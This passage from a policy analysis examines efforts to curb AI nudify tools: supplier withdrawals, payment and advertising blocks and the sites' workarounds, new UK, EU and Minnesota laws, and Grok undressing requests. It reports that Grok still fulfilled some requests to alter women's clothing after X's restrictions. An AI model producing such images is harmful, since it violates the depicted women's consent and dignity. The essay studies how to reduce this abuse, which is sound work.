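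MrDeepFakes is the best example of what a supplier can achieve by withdrawing its service. The site had survived years of press coverage, then closed within days of losing one service. No one has confirmed that the new law persuaded the supplier to leave, and the operators may have had other reasons to stop. Even so, none of the takedown requests that victims sent over the years had a comparable effect, because each could remove at most a page.

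### Payments and advertising

Nudify sites need income, which makes them more vulnerable than a volunteer forum. *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* (Mantzarlis, 2025) estimated that the business was worth up to $36 million a year. One site in ISD's sample claims to have paid more than $2.6 million in referral commissions, at up to 40% of what referred customers spent. If that is true, those customers spent at least $6.5 million.

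ISD found references to Square on 39 of the 181 sites, Stripe on 25 and PayPal on 20. It did not check whether the payments worked, and some sites may have displayed the logos only to look trustworthy. Some sites route card payments through cryptocurrency intermediaries, and at least four of the 28 that ISD examined closely accepted Telegram's in-app currency, which customers can buy through Apple or Google. One site with more than a million monthly visitors recruited people to take payments through their personal accounts and pass the money on.

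Such workarounds suggest that payment blocks reduce these sites' income, though they don't show by how much. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read them as a sign that the blocks are easy to evade, and for the operators they are. But an operator who hires strangers to collect money, and presumably gives them a cut, must expect to lose customers otherwise. A teenager with a bank card may not know how to buy cryptocurrency, and someone who fears discovery may not want to send money to a stranger.

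Meta's rules have also failed to keep advertisements for nudify tools off its platforms. ISD counted more than 600 identical advertisements for one tool on Facebook and Instagram between April and July 2025, some of which ran for months. On X, 3,674 accounts posted links to another tool more than 7,000 times. Indicator's *AI nudifiers pivot to video* found that nudify sites were still reaching customers through mainstream platforms and were adding short explicit videos to what they sell.

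Ding and colleagues also list lawsuits against nudify apps, and letters in which American attorneys general urged search engines and payment companies to act. A good test of any of these measures would compare the same sites' traffic and revenue before and after. The available estimates are snapshots of different groups of sites. Graphika estimated 24 million visitors to 34 providers in September 2023, and ISD estimated 40 million a month across 181 sites, so the higher figure does not show that removals failed.

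### Laws against making and supplying the tools

Until recently, most laws dealt with the images. Britain, the European Union and Minnesota now have laws aimed at the tools used to make them, though these laws differ in what they prohibit.

The British offence has been in force in England and Wales since 29 June 2026. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer a "thing" for use in creating intimate images of a person, with a maximum sentence of three years in prison. A "thing" can be a program, a service or electronic information. In *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, their explanation to Parliament, the ministers Hanson and Levitt (2026) say the offence covers apps, websites, AI models and bots, whether or not the people depicted consent.

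A tool qualifies if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think it was made or supplied for this use. A nudify app clearly qualifies, as does an adapter advertised for undressing people. A general image model probably does not, unless its maker promotes it for this use. A defendant can avoid conviction by proving that they took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual use. For a hosted service, those steps would presumably include refusals. For an open-weight model, they might include dataset filtering and concept erasure, but courts will have to decide whether safeguards that users can remove are enough.

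A company that runs a model-sharing site commits no offence by storing a user's file if it did not know what the file was and promptly removes it after finding out. A report that identifies the file therefore gives the company a legal reason to remove it. It is less clear whether this protection covers a site that also runs the tool for its visitors.

The offence also covers acts abroad by British citizens and companies, so it could affect one of the busiest nudify businesses, which ISD found registered in both England and Belize, with terms of service governed by Estonian law. An anonymous operator with no British connection faces much less risk of prosecution.

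The European ban is part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the EU's AI Act. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) describes two new prohibitions that apply from 2 December, one on child sexual abuse material and the other on images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without consent.

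According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, providers may not put on the EU market a system that can make such material unless it has adequate technical safeguards. The rule applies whether or not the provider intended the system for abuse, so it covers chatbots and photo editors that lack these safeguards as well as nudify apps. It might not cover most edits that put people in bikinis, since these don't necessarily show intimate parts.

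For open-weight models, much depends on what "adequate" means. Many open image models could pass if a safeguard only has to work by default, but the experiments on filtering and erasure suggest that few could if it has to survive fine-tuning. The AI Act's prohibition also applies to systems, which add components such as a user interface to a model, and not to models themselves. It therefore reaches someone who builds an app on an open model more easily than the developer who published the weights. The ban also covers those who use a system for this purpose, but the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so hobbyists at home are left to national criminal law.

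Minnesota's law is the most disputed. Mike Masnick (2026), of the technology blog Techdirt, objects that it applies even when the person depicted has agreed, and that it counts the inner thigh as an intimate part. He thinks the law violates the constitutional right to free speech. Elon Musk sued over the law, and in September 2026 a judge ruled against him, partly because he had waited almost three months to bring the case. A ruling about delay does not settle whether the law is constitutional. The lawsuit shows that the owner of a general-purpose chatbot considers the law a threat, but it is still unclear what the law means for someone who only publishes a model's weights.

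A ban that applies regardless of consent is easier to enforce, because prosecutors don't have to prove how each customer used the tool. It also takes a lawful tool away from adults who want pictures of themselves. The European approach avoids this in principle, but providers still need a way to know who has consented, and no image filter can determine that.

### People who move and people who stop

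Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied people who post on dedicated forums or ask strangers there for images. These people are among the most likely to look for another site when one is removed. People who try a tool because they happen to come across it may behave quite differently.

ISD's data on Grok give some idea of this second group. ISD counted more than 428,000 posts on X between November 2025 and 1 April 2026 that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance, most of them between late December and 11 January. After X restricted the feature, the number of requests fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March. Grok still fulfilled some requests, as Fontana and colleagues found, but most people had stopped asking in public.

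The novelty would have worn off even without X's restrictions, and some users may have switched to Grok's private app or a nudify site. Monthly traffic figures for the nudify sites would help show whether users moved there. A jump in the second half of January, just after the restrictions, would suggest that they did, while flat traffic would suggest that many people gave up. ISD published only a three-month total, which is too coarse to show any such change.

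The effect of a removal can therefore vary widely depending on who used the service. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20% of casual users and 90% of committed ones find a replacement. If 80% of a nudify app's customers are casual, closing it displaces 34% of its images and prevents 66%. If only 20% of a forum's members are casual, closing it displaces 76% and prevents 24%. Both sides of the argument can thus be right about the cases they have in mind.

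They also suggest which removals to try first. Restricting app-store searches, advertisements, card payments and search results has the most effect on people who have not yet found a tool or are unsure whether to use one. In ISD's data, search results, links from other sites, social media and advertisements together brought in about 47% of visits to the ten busiest nudify sites. The piracy research that Kamachee and colleagues cite found that this kind of friction had a modest but real effect. Deleting model files or closing forums mostly affects people who already know where else to look.

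Researchers could use Britain's new offence to measure this properly. The ten busiest nudify sites had 3.1 million British visits between December 2025 and February 2026. A synthetic control for Britain could be built from visits in other countries, where a new generator would raise traffic just as it would in Britain. That would remove the main weakness of the MrDeepFakes study. The baseline should end before 6 February 2026, when making such an image became an offence in its own right. Data from European comparison countries is usable only until the EU's own ban began to apply on 2 December. Visitors who hide their location would also make the result less reliable.
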